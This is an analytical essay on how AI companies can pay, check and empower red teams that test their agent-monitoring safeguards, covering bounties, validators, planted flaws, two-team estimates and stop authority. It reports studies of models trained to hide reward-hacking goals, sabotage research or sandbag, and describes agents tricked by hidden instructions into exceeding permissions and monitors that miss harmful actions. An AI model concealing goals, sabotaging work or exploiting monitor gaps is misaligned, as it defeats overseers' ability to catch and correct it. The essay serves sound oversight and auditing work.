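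Google's own reviewers decide how much to pay for each report to its programmes, within published limits. This seems tolerable for ordinary software bugs, since Google runs the programme to find them and would lose skilled participants if it got a reputation for underpaying. A company has a much stronger reason to give a report a low grade when the finding could delay a launch.

In their April 2024 policy brief *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, Rehse, Valet and Walter propose adding a third group, called validators, to the developer and the red team. The red team would try to provoke bad behaviour, and the validators would check each result and grade the harm. Both would be independent of the developer. They observe that companies had often asked red teamers to judge their own success, which makes it difficult to tie money to the results.

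In this scheme the developer pays for the testing, and the red team earns more when it finds more. A developer that has already tested its model well should therefore pay less. That is a sensible incentive, but it also means that every low grade saves the developer money. The developer could instead pay a fixed, non-refundable sum in advance. Low grades would then no longer save it money, but neither would testing well beforehand. That drawback seems acceptable, because the developer has much more money at stake in the launch date.

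Independent validators would have trouble judging control weaknesses without inside help, because the company's engineers may be the only people who know whether a second safeguard would stop an action that a monitor misses. The engineers could supply the facts in writing and leave the grading to the validators. The validators would receive the same fee whatever grade they chose, and they wouldn't need to know the launch date. When two validators disagree, the decision-maker should see both grades, because an average would hide the disagreement.

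### Paying people to admit bad news

Penalties for missed flaws are meant to make testers thorough, but they can also make them hide mistakes they have already made. Older work in economics explains how to limit this.

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, modelled a manager who learns before the boss does that a project will probably fail. The boss wants to know early enough to cancel it. If the manager gets a bonus for success and nothing otherwise, admitting the problem means giving up any remaining chance of the bonus, so the manager stays silent unless the boss pays something for the admission.

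Suppose success earns a manager a bonus of $100,000 and an early warning of failure earns $30,000. A manager who thinks the project has a 20 per cent chance of success expects $20,000 from keeping quiet, and so gives the warning. At a 50 per cent chance, the manager expects $50,000 from keeping quiet, and so says nothing and the project continues. The manager gives the warning whenever the chance of success is below 30 per cent. In Levitt and Snyder's solution, success always pays most, an early warning pays less, and a failure without a warning pays least.

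Paying managers to admit that a project will probably fail weakens their incentive to work hard. Once the boss cancels a project, nobody can find out whether it would have succeeded, so a lazy manager's warning looks the same as a diligent one's. To keep managers working hard, the boss needs to offer a larger success bonus and should promise to let some projects continue even when they will probably lose money. That promise doesn't carry over well to AI safeguards. In the model, the boss bears the loss from a doomed project, but strangers could suffer if a company ignored a severe control weakness to keep its engineers motivated.

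The engineer who built a monitor is in much the same position as the manager. A red team is closer to an outside auditor. Levitt and Snyder consider outside auditors valuable because auditors are not responsible for the problems they report, but note that an auditor who later discovers a fraud they missed has something to hide. A red team that approves a monitor and later discovers its own mistake has the same incentive to hide it.

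A penalty should therefore be much smaller, or zero, when the team reports its own earlier miss. Otherwise the team has a financial reason to hope that nobody else looks. Levitt and Snyder describe a similar pattern in police departments, where severe punishment for discovered problems encourages officers to protect themselves from blame, and little bad news reaches their superiors.

Penalties also have to be much larger than rewards to have the same effect. In the earlier invented example, a reward of slightly more than 31,000 dollars would make a full report worthwhile. A penalty would have to increase by more than 1.5 million dollars to do the same, because the tester would pay it only one time in 50. Few testers could pay that much. Penalising red teams would also require a way to measure misses, like the repeat checks used to set accuracy pay in Gujarat.

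Setting the same penalty per miss for every team can also be unfair, because the team that agrees to test the most complicated monitoring system will probably miss more than a team that tests a simple one. Good testers will then avoid the systems that most need their attention.

### An experiment on rewarding new attacks

People who search at the same time often find the same flaws. Paying extra for new kinds of attack should encourage them to look for different ones, as Rehse, Valet and Walter suggested in their policy brief. They then tested the idea in two experiments, registering their predictions before running either one. Walter's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), describes both experiments in full.

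The experiments took place in April and July 2025, with 521 and 554 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant held three chats with a small language model with weak safeguards and tried to make it produce harassing text. Software immediately scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harassing it was. It also scored each reply's novelty by measuring how far its meaning was from that of the most similar earlier reply in the same experimental group.

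About half the participants saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus based on it. The others saw a novelty score as well and earned a bonus based on the two multiplied together, so a very harassing reply that resembled someone else's paid little. Multiplying by a number below 1 lowered their pay, which might have discouraged them, so in July the researchers changed the novelty multiplier to run from 1 to 2. This group would then earn at least as much as the other for the same harassment score.

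Participants who earned money for novelty did worse on the combined measure in both experiments:

| Average score | April: harassment only | April: harassment × novelty | July: harassment only | July: harassment × novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Combined | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Their replies were clearly less harassing and barely more novel. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages in July, when the novelty group had the more generous terms, so low pay is an unlikely explanation. Walter thinks pursuing two goals at once overloaded people. This is related to Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, although here the organisers measured and paid for both goals.

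The researchers can safely reject their prediction that novelty pay would bring an improvement. The evidence that it did harm is weaker. If the pay schemes had made no difference, a gap in the combined score at least as large as the one observed would have appeared about 5 per cent of the time in April and 7 per cent in July.

Among replies that passed a minimum level of harassment, those from the novelty group were usually more novel. Walter concludes that organisers should set a quality threshold before they reward novelty. The advice is reasonable, but the comparison leaves out everyone whose attempts failed, and the novelty group had more failures. The people who remained in that group may have been better at the task.

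Skill mattered much more than the pay scheme. Participants in the top half by earnings produced nearly all the useful results, while many participants relied on obvious approaches that worked badly. An earlier draft, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), also compared results per euro of bonus. For the same combined score, the novelty scheme cost less in April and more in July, mostly because of how the researchers had set the multiplier.

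The experiments used online workers who attacked a weak model for about half an hour and had no power to delay a launch. Professionals with weeks to spend might manage two goals without trouble. The experiments still give a company a reason to spend money on finding good testers first, and to try a new payment formula on a small scale before relying on it.

### What AI bounties pay for today

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the prominent rewards are for finding ways to misuse the models. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a new technique that made its models answer a broad set of dangerous biological questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar technique. Both accepted only approved applicants, who had to sign confidentiality agreements.

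None of the programmes in the comparison pays for flaws in the monitors that watch a company's own agents. The closest they come is paying for reports of agents that exceed their authority. OpenAI pays for cases in which an agent gets past its intended permission limits or acts without the user properly understanding or confirming the action. Google pays up to $20,000 across its AI programme and gives high priority to "rogue actions" that clearly harm security. In many of these cases, an outside attacker has tricked the agent with hidden instructions, and the flaw is in a product that customers use.

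OpenAI had rewarded only six findings when the post appeared, and its recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that the systems were already fairly robust, but also mentions low publicity and stingy grading as possible causes. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right because the company didn't say which reports it had accepted or rejected.

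OpenAI also said that a flaw should be reproducible at least half the time. The post objects that a single success can be enough to cause great harm. This objection is strong for weapons advice, since someone who fails can quietly try again, but somewhat weaker for a monitor. A monitor that misses one dangerous action in ten will probably catch an agent's first attempt, and the company can then shut the agent down. But a monitor that misses four in ten is very bad, and under a 50 per cent rule a tester who demonstrated this would earn nothing.

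A private bounty for control weaknesses seems feasible. The company could invite a few dozen vetted people, give them a copy of the monitoring system with no customer data in it, and have independent validators grade what they find. The company would probably have to pay far more than $250.

### Testers who want to stop the launch

A more adversarial approach is to hire testers who would be glad if the launch failed. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) give an economic reason for paying opposing sides, as in a court case, instead of one neutral investigator.

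Imagine that an executive can launch a model, postpone it, or choose a limited release as a compromise. Evidence that the safeguards work favours a launch, and evidence of a control weakness favours postponement. If the executive sees both kinds or neither, the limited release is the best choice. The executive can't tell how hard anyone searched, so bonuses can depend only on the decision. Looking for one kind of evidence takes effort worth $10,000 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

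A single investigator could earn a bonus whenever the evidence moves the executive away from the compromise. Searching one side gives a 30 per cent chance of that. Searching both sides raises it only to 42 per cent, because evidence found on both sides cancels out. The second search takes another $10,000 of effort, so the bonus must be about $83,000 to make the extra 12 percentage points worthwhile. On average the company then pays $35,000 for $20,000 worth of work. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would be large enough, since the second search would be at least as likely to cancel the first finding as to supply the only one.

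Now suppose one person earns a bonus only if the executive launches, and another only if the executive postpones. Each earns the bonus 21 per cent of the time, and a bonus of about $48,000 covers the cost of the search. The company pays $20,000 on average, and neither has a reason to stop searching halfway. People who already care about the outcome may cost even less to hire. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that extends this work, found that hiring partisan agents costs less than hiring impartial ones.

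A product team with a launch date already advocates for release, often with considerable influence. By this reasoning, the company should balance it with an advocate for delay instead of asking its red team to be neutral. An online commenter made a similar proposal for Anthropic, suggesting outside red teamers with a strong motive to stop deployment. Anthropic could invite competitors to do the testing, or offer so much money that testers would need little help. The commenter argued that a company worth $30 billion could easily afford $100 million a year in prizes.

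Participants in the discussion raised several practical difficulties. Outsiders might steal the company's intellectual property, and a company may not want anyone to know that it has trained a new model. Complex tests require a lot of support from the company's engineers. It can also be hard to verify that a tester has done good work. One participant added that paid testers are least necessary for simple attempts to make a public model misbehave, because a company that wrongly claims its model is safe will quickly be embarrassed. The public doesn't test internal monitors, so there is a stronger case for paying someone to test them, but secrecy is also a greater concern.

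Paying testers when a launch is postponed would also damage their credibility. An executive who knows that a tester earns a large bonus for stopping the launch will discount the whole report, including its true findings. Dewatripont and Tirole's scheme ties pay to the decision because, in their model, nobody can pay for the evidence itself. Independent validators would make it possible to pay for evidence, so a company could choose testers who are keen to find reasons for delay and pay them for each serious weakness they demonstrate, whatever the executive decides.

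### A banking rule and company shares

European banks employ control staff, such as risk managers and compliance officers, whose job includes objecting to profitable plans. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, banks must pay these staff according to how well they do their own jobs, regardless of the results of the business units they oversee. Guidance from the European Banking Authority adds that most of their pay should be fixed.

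At an AI company, a similar rule would stop a red teamer's bonus from depending on a launch date or on sales of the model under test. It would also stop the head of the product from making decisions about that bonus. Both changes would leave the red teamer with less to lose personally by causing a delay.

The rule separates control staff's pay from the performance of the unit they oversee, but not from that of the whole bank. The same directive requires banks to pay part of many senior employees' bonuses in shares or similar instruments. This distinction makes sense in a large bank, where one trading desk has a modest effect on the share price. But an AI company may depend on a single family of models, so a tester who holds its shares has a financial stake in the launch they are assessing.

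For most testers that stake is small, as in the earlier example. It is also too small to support the argument that shares make testers careful because an accident would hurt the company.

A ban on shares would be simple to explain to the public, but it could make recruitment harder when rivals offer equity. The company could instead protect testers when a delay would affect them most. If employees are about to sell shares, it could promise to buy the red team's shares at the price set before testing began. The team's findings would then not affect what its members received for their shares. Senior people with very large shareholdings probably shouldn't supervise the red team or grade its findings.

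The banking directive also contains a more practical kind of penalty. If staff can expose a bank to serious risk, the bank must hold back at least 40 per cent of their bonuses for several years and be able to reduce the bonuses if things go wrong. A company could likewise hold back part of a red team's bonus and cancel it if someone showed that the team had hidden a flaw. The company would then not have to recover money that a tester had already spent. But cancelling the bonus for an honest miss would bring back all the problems of penalties.

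### False alarms and angry engineers

The most common practical complaint about bounties is that they attract bad reports. Most reports to Google's programmes don't uncover a bug. Wang and colleagues add that in 2025, people used AI writing tools to send bounty programmes so many worthless submissions that reviewers sometimes couldn't handle them all. If an engineer needs half a day to check a report and one report in 20 is genuine, finding each real flaw takes an average of ten days of checking.

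A control red team is less likely to produce false reports than a public programme. The team is small and its members are known, so a tester who repeatedly raises false alarms will have later reports given low priority. Validators can also demand a working demonstration before they accept a finding. The main danger is a false alarm that automatically delays a launch. A check by a second person within a day or two would prevent most of these delays without giving the company a chance to suppress the report.

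Damage to cooperation is harder to avoid. Red teamers need engineers to explain how a monitor works, but engineers may be reluctant to help someone earn $150,000 by exposing a mistake in their own code. Testers may also stop helping each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that bonuses for individual projects can draw people away from team efforts where nobody can measure individual contributions. A tester with half an idea might keep it secret for a month, even though a colleague could have completed it in an afternoon.

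Paying the bounty to the whole team would reduce the secrecy, but would also let weaker members profit from the stronger members' work. Engineers could receive a share for helping to find a flaw or repairing it quickly. Levitt and Snyder point to the Japanese practice of *kaizen*, or continuous improvement, in which companies reward workers for solving a problem and don't punish them because it exists. But nobody should earn money from a flaw in code they wrote, because an engineer could otherwise build a weakness into a monitor, tell a friend on the red team where to look, and split the reward.

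## Checking whether a red team is finding what it should

A report of no flaws means little unless the company, board or regulator relying on it has some idea of the team's detection rate, the share of existing flaws that the team finds and reports. They cannot check the team's work by repeating a measurement, as the inspectors did in Gujarat, so they have to estimate the rate by planting flaws for the team to find, having a second team search separately, or comparing the team's reports with later incidents.

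### Planted flaws

A planted flaw is a known flaw that someone outside the red team secretly inserts to see whether the team finds and reports it. For example, a board might have an engineer make ten changes to a copy of the company's monitoring system, each of which lets a different harmful action through. The engineer uses a copy because a flaw planted in the working system would be a real control weakness. If the team reports seven of the ten flaws, its estimated detection rate is 70 per cent.

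Ten flaws are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent, so the team may miss almost two flaws in three or hardly any. If the chance of a serious weakness was 50 per cent before the test and the team found no real one, a detection rate of 70 per cent still leaves a 23 per cent chance that a weakness exists. That chance is 39 per cent at the bottom of the interval, where a board could reasonably postpone a launch, and 7 per cent at the top, where it could reasonably approve one. Finding 70 flaws out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 60 to 79 per cent, but inventing 100 convincing flaws would be a large project.

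Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that red-teams other models by holding hundreds of conversations with them. The agent found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had trained into test models, although a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. A commenter pointed out that it missed deliberately poor research and code written only to pass its tests, and considered these among the more dangerous behaviours. A red team's overall detection rate can be much higher than its rate for the flaws that matter most.

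### Realism and secrecy

Airports have long used planted flaws to test baggage screeners. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals the test. At the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners caught 88 per cent of these images. But 51 professional screeners who rated a sample of the images judged that about a third contained visible errors or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of images of loose items in trays but only 8 per cent of images of bags. A screener could therefore catch some of the fake weapons by noticing bad picture editing.

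A red team could likewise recognize a planted flaw by a recent edit or an unfamiliar coding style. One remedy is to reintroduce weaknesses the company has already found and fixed, since these occurred naturally, but testers who remember them could not take part.

Planted flaws can also change what people look for. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that was usually absent. They missed fewer Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always or often contained one. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each target appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that people were looking for shapes like the one they had seen most, rather than searching more thoroughly. A red team that meets the same kind of planted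 flaw in every test might improve its score without getting better at finding other kinds.

Word of a covert test can easily reach the people being tested. In April 2006, while undercover federal inspectors were testing the third of 14 US airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sent about 388 staff an e-mail describing the inspectors' methods and one tester's appearance. A senior official recalled it within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had already read it. Nobody told the inspectors, who could otherwise have changed their methods at the remaining airports. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) concluded that the e-mail had compromised the tests. TSA disagreed, saying that airport police had spread the warning first and that its duty officer hadn't meant to tip anyone off.

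When flaws are planted to test a red team, the team must not know what they are, and neither should the engineers it talks to every day. One or two people with no stake in the launch should hold the list. An executive who wants to launch could plant easy flaws to make a report of no real flaws look convincing, or very obscure ones to discredit a team that had found something serious.

### The 2025 auditing game

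In an auditing game, one group trains an AI model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. The flaw is in the model's behaviour rather than in a safeguard, but the game measures detection in the same way.

For Anthropic's 2025 game, researchers trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective related to reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers intended. Human teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

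The result shows that skilled people can find a concealed objective, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would find flaws in general, because all four teams examined the same one. Even for that flaw, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. Anthropic points out that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. It therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The agents won 13 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent when the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so these scores may overstate their ability.

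How a hidden behaviour is planted greatly affects how often it is found. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into 56 models and let an AI investigator make ten guesses about each. Its average success rate was 51 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. The rate fell to 22 per cent on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. Testing the investigator only on the easier models would have greatly overestimated its success rate on the harder ones.

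In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) came closer to checking a company's actual release process. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who helps run Anthropic's real audits, working with an AI agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, which made them easier to catch.

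The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when condensing thousands of conversations into a report. The human auditor found the evidence by reading individual conversations. A board that receives only a summary of a red team's work could miss a serious finding in the same way, even if nobody meant to soften it.

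In a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. After up to 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With more time and additional methods, it classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that they tested too few models to estimate a detection rate. The false positives are a reason to include clean systems in any such test, because a team that reported every system as flawed would otherwise get a perfect score.

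None of these searches could have delayed a real launch. The games measure whether people can find a flaw when they have no reason to avoid finding it, not whether they would report one if doing so would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Planting flaws before a real launch

To detect softening, a company has to plant flaws in a search that matters. A tester who recognises a planted flaw can safely report it, since it won't delay anything, and still omit a real one. If the tester can't tell which flaws are planted, omitting any of them is risky. In the earlier invented example, the tester had a 2 per cent chance of being caught omitting a serious flaw. If one serious flaw in five is planted, that chance rises to about 22 per cent.

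If a red team's report omits a planted flaw, that doesn't prove the team hid it, because the tester may have missed it. The team's logs may show whether an attack succeeded and nobody reported it. It is easier to show that the team understated the flaw's severity if the person who planted it recorded beforehand why it deserved a "high" rating. The same flaw can also test the managers above the red team. If the team rates it "high" but it is rated "medium" in the report the executives read, someone changed the rating in between. Before the executives made their decision, the company would have to tell them that the flaw was planted.

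A company could also compare searches made under different levels of pressure. Suppose a team finds eight of ten planted flaws in quiet months but only four of ten just before launches. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in 12, so the company should look for an explanation before accusing anyone. The obvious explanation other than softening is haste, which the company can largely rule out by giving the team the same number of days in both periods.

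### Two teams working separately

Planted flaws measure how well a team finds flaws that someone else already knows about. Two separate searches can give an estimate of how many unknown flaws remain.

Suppose the first team finds 20 control weaknesses, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team's 15 findings serve as a sample of all the flaws. The first team found 10 of them, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the flaws, its 20 findings are two thirds of the total, so the total is 30. In general, if the first team finds *A* flaws and the second finds *B*, the estimated total is

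*N* = (*A* × *B*) / overlap.

Together the teams found 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain unseen. The calculation assumes that the second team was as likely to find a flaw the first team had found as one it had missed.

Now suppose the first team withholds 40 per cent of its findings, chosen at random:

| | Full reporting | First team withholds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| First team reports | 20 | 12 |
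| Second team reports | 15 | 15 |
| On both lists | 10 | 6 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 30 |
| First team's share of the second team's findings | 67% | 40% |

The estimated total stays the same because the first team's list and the overlap shrink in proportion. But the first team's list now includes only 40 per cent of the second team's findings, which reveals its lower detection rate. It can't avoid this by choosing what to withhold unless it knows what the second team found. Both teams should therefore hand in their lists before either sees the other's.

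If the first team's detection rate were two thirds, it would report six or fewer of the 15 about 3 per cent of the time. That is fairly strong evidence, but only if the company has good reason to expect two thirds, for instance from planted flaws or earlier tests. Without such a baseline, 40 per cent may just be the team's normal detection rate.

#### Flaws that both teams miss

The estimate is too low because some flaws are harder to find than others. For example, a system might have 20 easy flaws, each of which each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10 per cent chance. On average each team finds 20 flaws, and about 16 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 24, so the teams appear to have found practically everything, but they have missed about 16 of the 40 flaws, nearly all of them hard.

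Red teams with the same training, assumptions or tools are also more likely to find and miss the same flaws. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same security flaws within days or weeks of each other, before the flaws became public. Those flaws may have been easy to find. But if two red teams use the same AI model, their lists may agree because the model searches the same way for both. Both teams may also have a reason to soften their findings. If they depend on the company for future work, both could leave out the flaw most likely to stop the launch.

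If the company assigns the teams to different monitors, however, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

#### Experience from software inspection

The formula comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. Software engineers adapted it for inspecting documents and code, treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics that uses the same method, describes two of the software studies. Eick and colleagues applied the method to 13 review sessions, but didn't know the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues put between 15 and 29 known defects back into each of four documents before professionals inspected them, so they could compare the estimates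 with the true number.

Two inspectors may not be enough. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four as the minimum for suitable estimates. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that account for differences in how hard bugs are to find and how skilled testers are. These versions should reduce the error from hard-to-find flaws, but no formula can count flaws that every tester is bound to miss.

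Serious control weaknesses may also be too rare for this method to give a reliable estimate. If one team finds three and the other finds two, the estimated total is three when both of the second team's findings are shared, and six when only one is. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. A common correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which would give 11. A board shouldn't put much weight on that number, because a single shared finding would cut it to five.

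### What a gap between two teams means

US nursing homes provide a large example of second inspections. State inspectors visit the homes regularly, and federal inspectors later re-inspect a few of them. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nursing Homes* (2008) analysed 976 of these re-inspections, made between 2002 and 2007. In about 15 per cent of them, the state team had missed at least one serious deficiency, meaning one that harmed residents or put them in immediate danger. In about 70 per cent, it had missed at least one less serious deficiency. The homes weren't a representative sample, so the figures don't apply to all state inspections.

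The gaps had several causes. In the surveys for GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009), nearly two thirds of state directors said inspectors' inexperience at least sometimes led them to understate problems. Directors in seven states said pressure from the industry or legislators may have compromised inspections, and in five states 40 per cent of inspectors reported a practice of not citing certain deficiencies. Inexperience calls for training, while the other two problems are closer to softening findings.

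The pattern of disagreement between two red teams can help to distinguish a weak team from one that softens its findings. A weak team will probably miss flaws of every grade, especially obscure ones. A team that softens its findings might report most of the trivial flaws on the other team's list but few of the ones that would delay a launch. The grades can also help. Suppose two teams grade ten shared flaws and disagree about eight, and the first team gives the lower grade every time. If the teams were equally strict, that would happen only once in 256 times. The first team may use a stricter definition of "high", so the company should also compare its grades from tests where no launch was at stake.

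A second team can also check a testing team's results by running its own tests. GAO reported in 2016 that an independent contractor's tests had shown that TSA's own covert tests probably overstated how well its airport screeners performed.

### Comparison with later incidents

After deployment, a company can compare the red team's reports with the incidents that occur. For each incident, an investigator would ask whether the weakness behind it existed at the time of the test, whether it was within the team's scope, and whether the team reported it and at what grade. A team that never had access to a monitor shouldn't be blamed for missing a flaw in it.

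Judging a red team only by the number of incidents it failed to predict would be unfair, because companies repair many of the flaws that red teams report. Suppose a system has 30 flaws, the team reports 20, and the company repairs 18 of those. The team missed 10 of the 12 flaws that remain. If each remaining flaw is equally likely to cause an incident, five in six incidents will come from flaws the team missed, even though it found two thirds of the original 30.

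Comparing reports with each other is fairer. If weaknesses graded "medium" just before launches later cause serious incidents more often than those graded "medium" at other times, launch pressure may have affected the grades. The disputed study of drug approvals near FDA deadlines used this kind of comparison, and its critics' objections would apply here too, since systems tested in a hurry may differ in other ways.

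Incidents also happen too slowly to guide the launch decision. A weakness with a 1 per cent chance of causing an incident each month has an 89 per cent chance of causing none in its first year. And a control weakness can hide the harm it causes, because the company may never learn about a harmful action that its monitor missed. The company could find some of these cases by keeping records of what agents did and examining them later with better monitors. OpenAI has replayed old cases with new safeguards, which shows that this is practical when the records exist.

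### Cost and trust

Checking a red team's work with a second team costs little compared with a delay. If the second team cost $400,000 and a month's delay cost $500 million, the team would cost as much as about 35 minutes of delay. Skilled testers are the main constraint, because a second team takes them away from other systems that may not have been red-teamed at all. A company could reserve the second team for the monitors whose failure would do the most harm, and have both teams work at the same time so that the check doesn't delay the launch.

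Damage to trust is harder to estimate. Testers may see a planted flaw as a trap, particularly if missing it affects their pay. Airport screeners told TSA that parts of their annual exam caused anxiety that hurt their performance, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*. TSA divided the exam into quarterly parts and allowed practice runs on the practical tests. Pass rates then improved, but making the exam easier would also have raised them. The exam was announced in advance and screeners could lose their jobs for failing it, so it is only a rough guide to how red teamers would react to secret tests.

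The company could tell testers before they start that some flaws will be planted, without saying which ones, and reveal them soon after the search. It could also judge the whole team over several tests instead of blaming one person for one miss. Testers should be able to question whether a planted flaw was realistic. If a planted flaw takes up four of a tester's 15 days, the company should add four days to the search.

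## Who must act on a finding, and how to make delays smaller

A red team that finds every flaw still protects nobody if the people who receive its reports can ignore them. This also affects what testers write, because few people will risk a quarrel over a report that can't change anything. Few may want to be solely responsible for stopping a launch, either.

### Advice, stop authority and a duty to answer

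Under OpenAI's framework, testers only advise, and the company's leadership decides. A company could instead give its red team the authority to block deployment until the team agrees to it. A middle course is to require a named decision-maker to answer each serious finding in writing before deployment.

Companies' published policies often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the developers used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests. Some of the policies have also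 changed since.

A tester who only advises has less to lose by being blunt. In the earlier invented example, a full report cost the tester $51,000 because it was certain to delay the launch, while softening it cost $20,000 on average. If the company follows the team's advice only three times in ten, the expected cost of a full report falls to about $15,000, which is less than the cost of softening it. But *v*, what the tester gains from reporting in full, probably falls too. It is hard to spend a third week on a difficult attack if executives will usually overrule the report.

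Giving the tester authority to stop a launch reverses both effects. The tester knows that the report will matter, which may be worth a lot to someone who took the job to prevent disasters. But everyone knows who stopped the launch. If that doubled the personal cost to $100,000, a full report would cost the tester $101,000, and the tester would need other reasons worth $81,000 to write it. No one has published data on which effect is larger in AI red teams.

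Authority to stop a launch could also make testers more cautious, because the same tester would grade a flaw and decide whether the launch proceeds. A tester who rates a flaw "high" and lets the launch proceed will have to explain that choice if something goes wrong, so "medium" is a safer rating for the tester. The tester may also wait for near-certainty before reporting anything, since a mistaken stop could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

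Boeing's experience shows that a formal power to refuse may do little to protect an employee. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. They can withhold approval, but Boeing pays them. In 2020 the House Transportation Committee published a report on Boeing's 737 MAX, after two crashes of the aircraft had killed 346 people. The report cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of these employees perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. This suggests that a red team with authority to stop a deployment needs managers who can't punish it for using that authority, though the survey doesn't show that anyone approved something they should have refused. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that forbids supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering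 with employees' approval work for the FAA.

The case for stop authority is stronger when stops are brief and routine. In August 2026, OpenAI described a rule of this kind. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The teams don't have to prove that the danger is real, and they share responsibility for the pause. A control red team could have a similar power to hold a deployment for three days, after which only the decision-maker could extend the hold. If a month's delay costs $500 million, a three-day hold costs about $50 million. That is still enough to make a tester hesitate, but a mistake would be much easier to forgive.

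### What a written answer should contain

When a finding could delay a release by weeks, requiring an executive to respond to it is probably better than giving the red team authority to stop the release. Suppose a red team reports that a monitor misses four in ten harmful actions of one kind. Before the launch, a named executive would have to state whether the company has repaired the monitor, restricted what the agents can do, or accepted the risk, and why. The response should reproduce the team's wording and grade, which would prevent a manager from softening the finding before it reaches the executive.

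US transport safety works in a similar way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to change anything. Federal law requires the transportation secretary to answer, within 90 days, each recommendation the board makes to the department and to give detailed reasons for any refusal.

A written answer makes it easy to trace a bad decision to the executive who made it. It also spares the tester some of the blame for a delay, because the executive chose to delay.

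An executive could still mark many findings "risk accepted" with little thought. To make that harder, the company could set an expiry date on each acceptance and let the red team note whether the executive's response addresses the flaw. If the executive says the flaw has been fixed, someone other than the engineer who fixed it should test the fix.

### The Belfer Center's count of public responses

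AI companies seldom give outside testers a public answer of this kind. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports appeared between March 2023 and August 2026 and contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

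The researchers first narrowed these to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent).

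On these figures alone, companies may have acted on as few as 25 of the 179 findings or on nearly all of them. A company that quietly repaired a monitor would count as not responding, even if it kept quiet because the details would help an attacker. So would a company that announced a new safeguard without crediting the outside report, perhaps because its own staff had already found the same flaw. The sample also leaves out findings that testers delivered privately and never published, which would include many control weaknesses.

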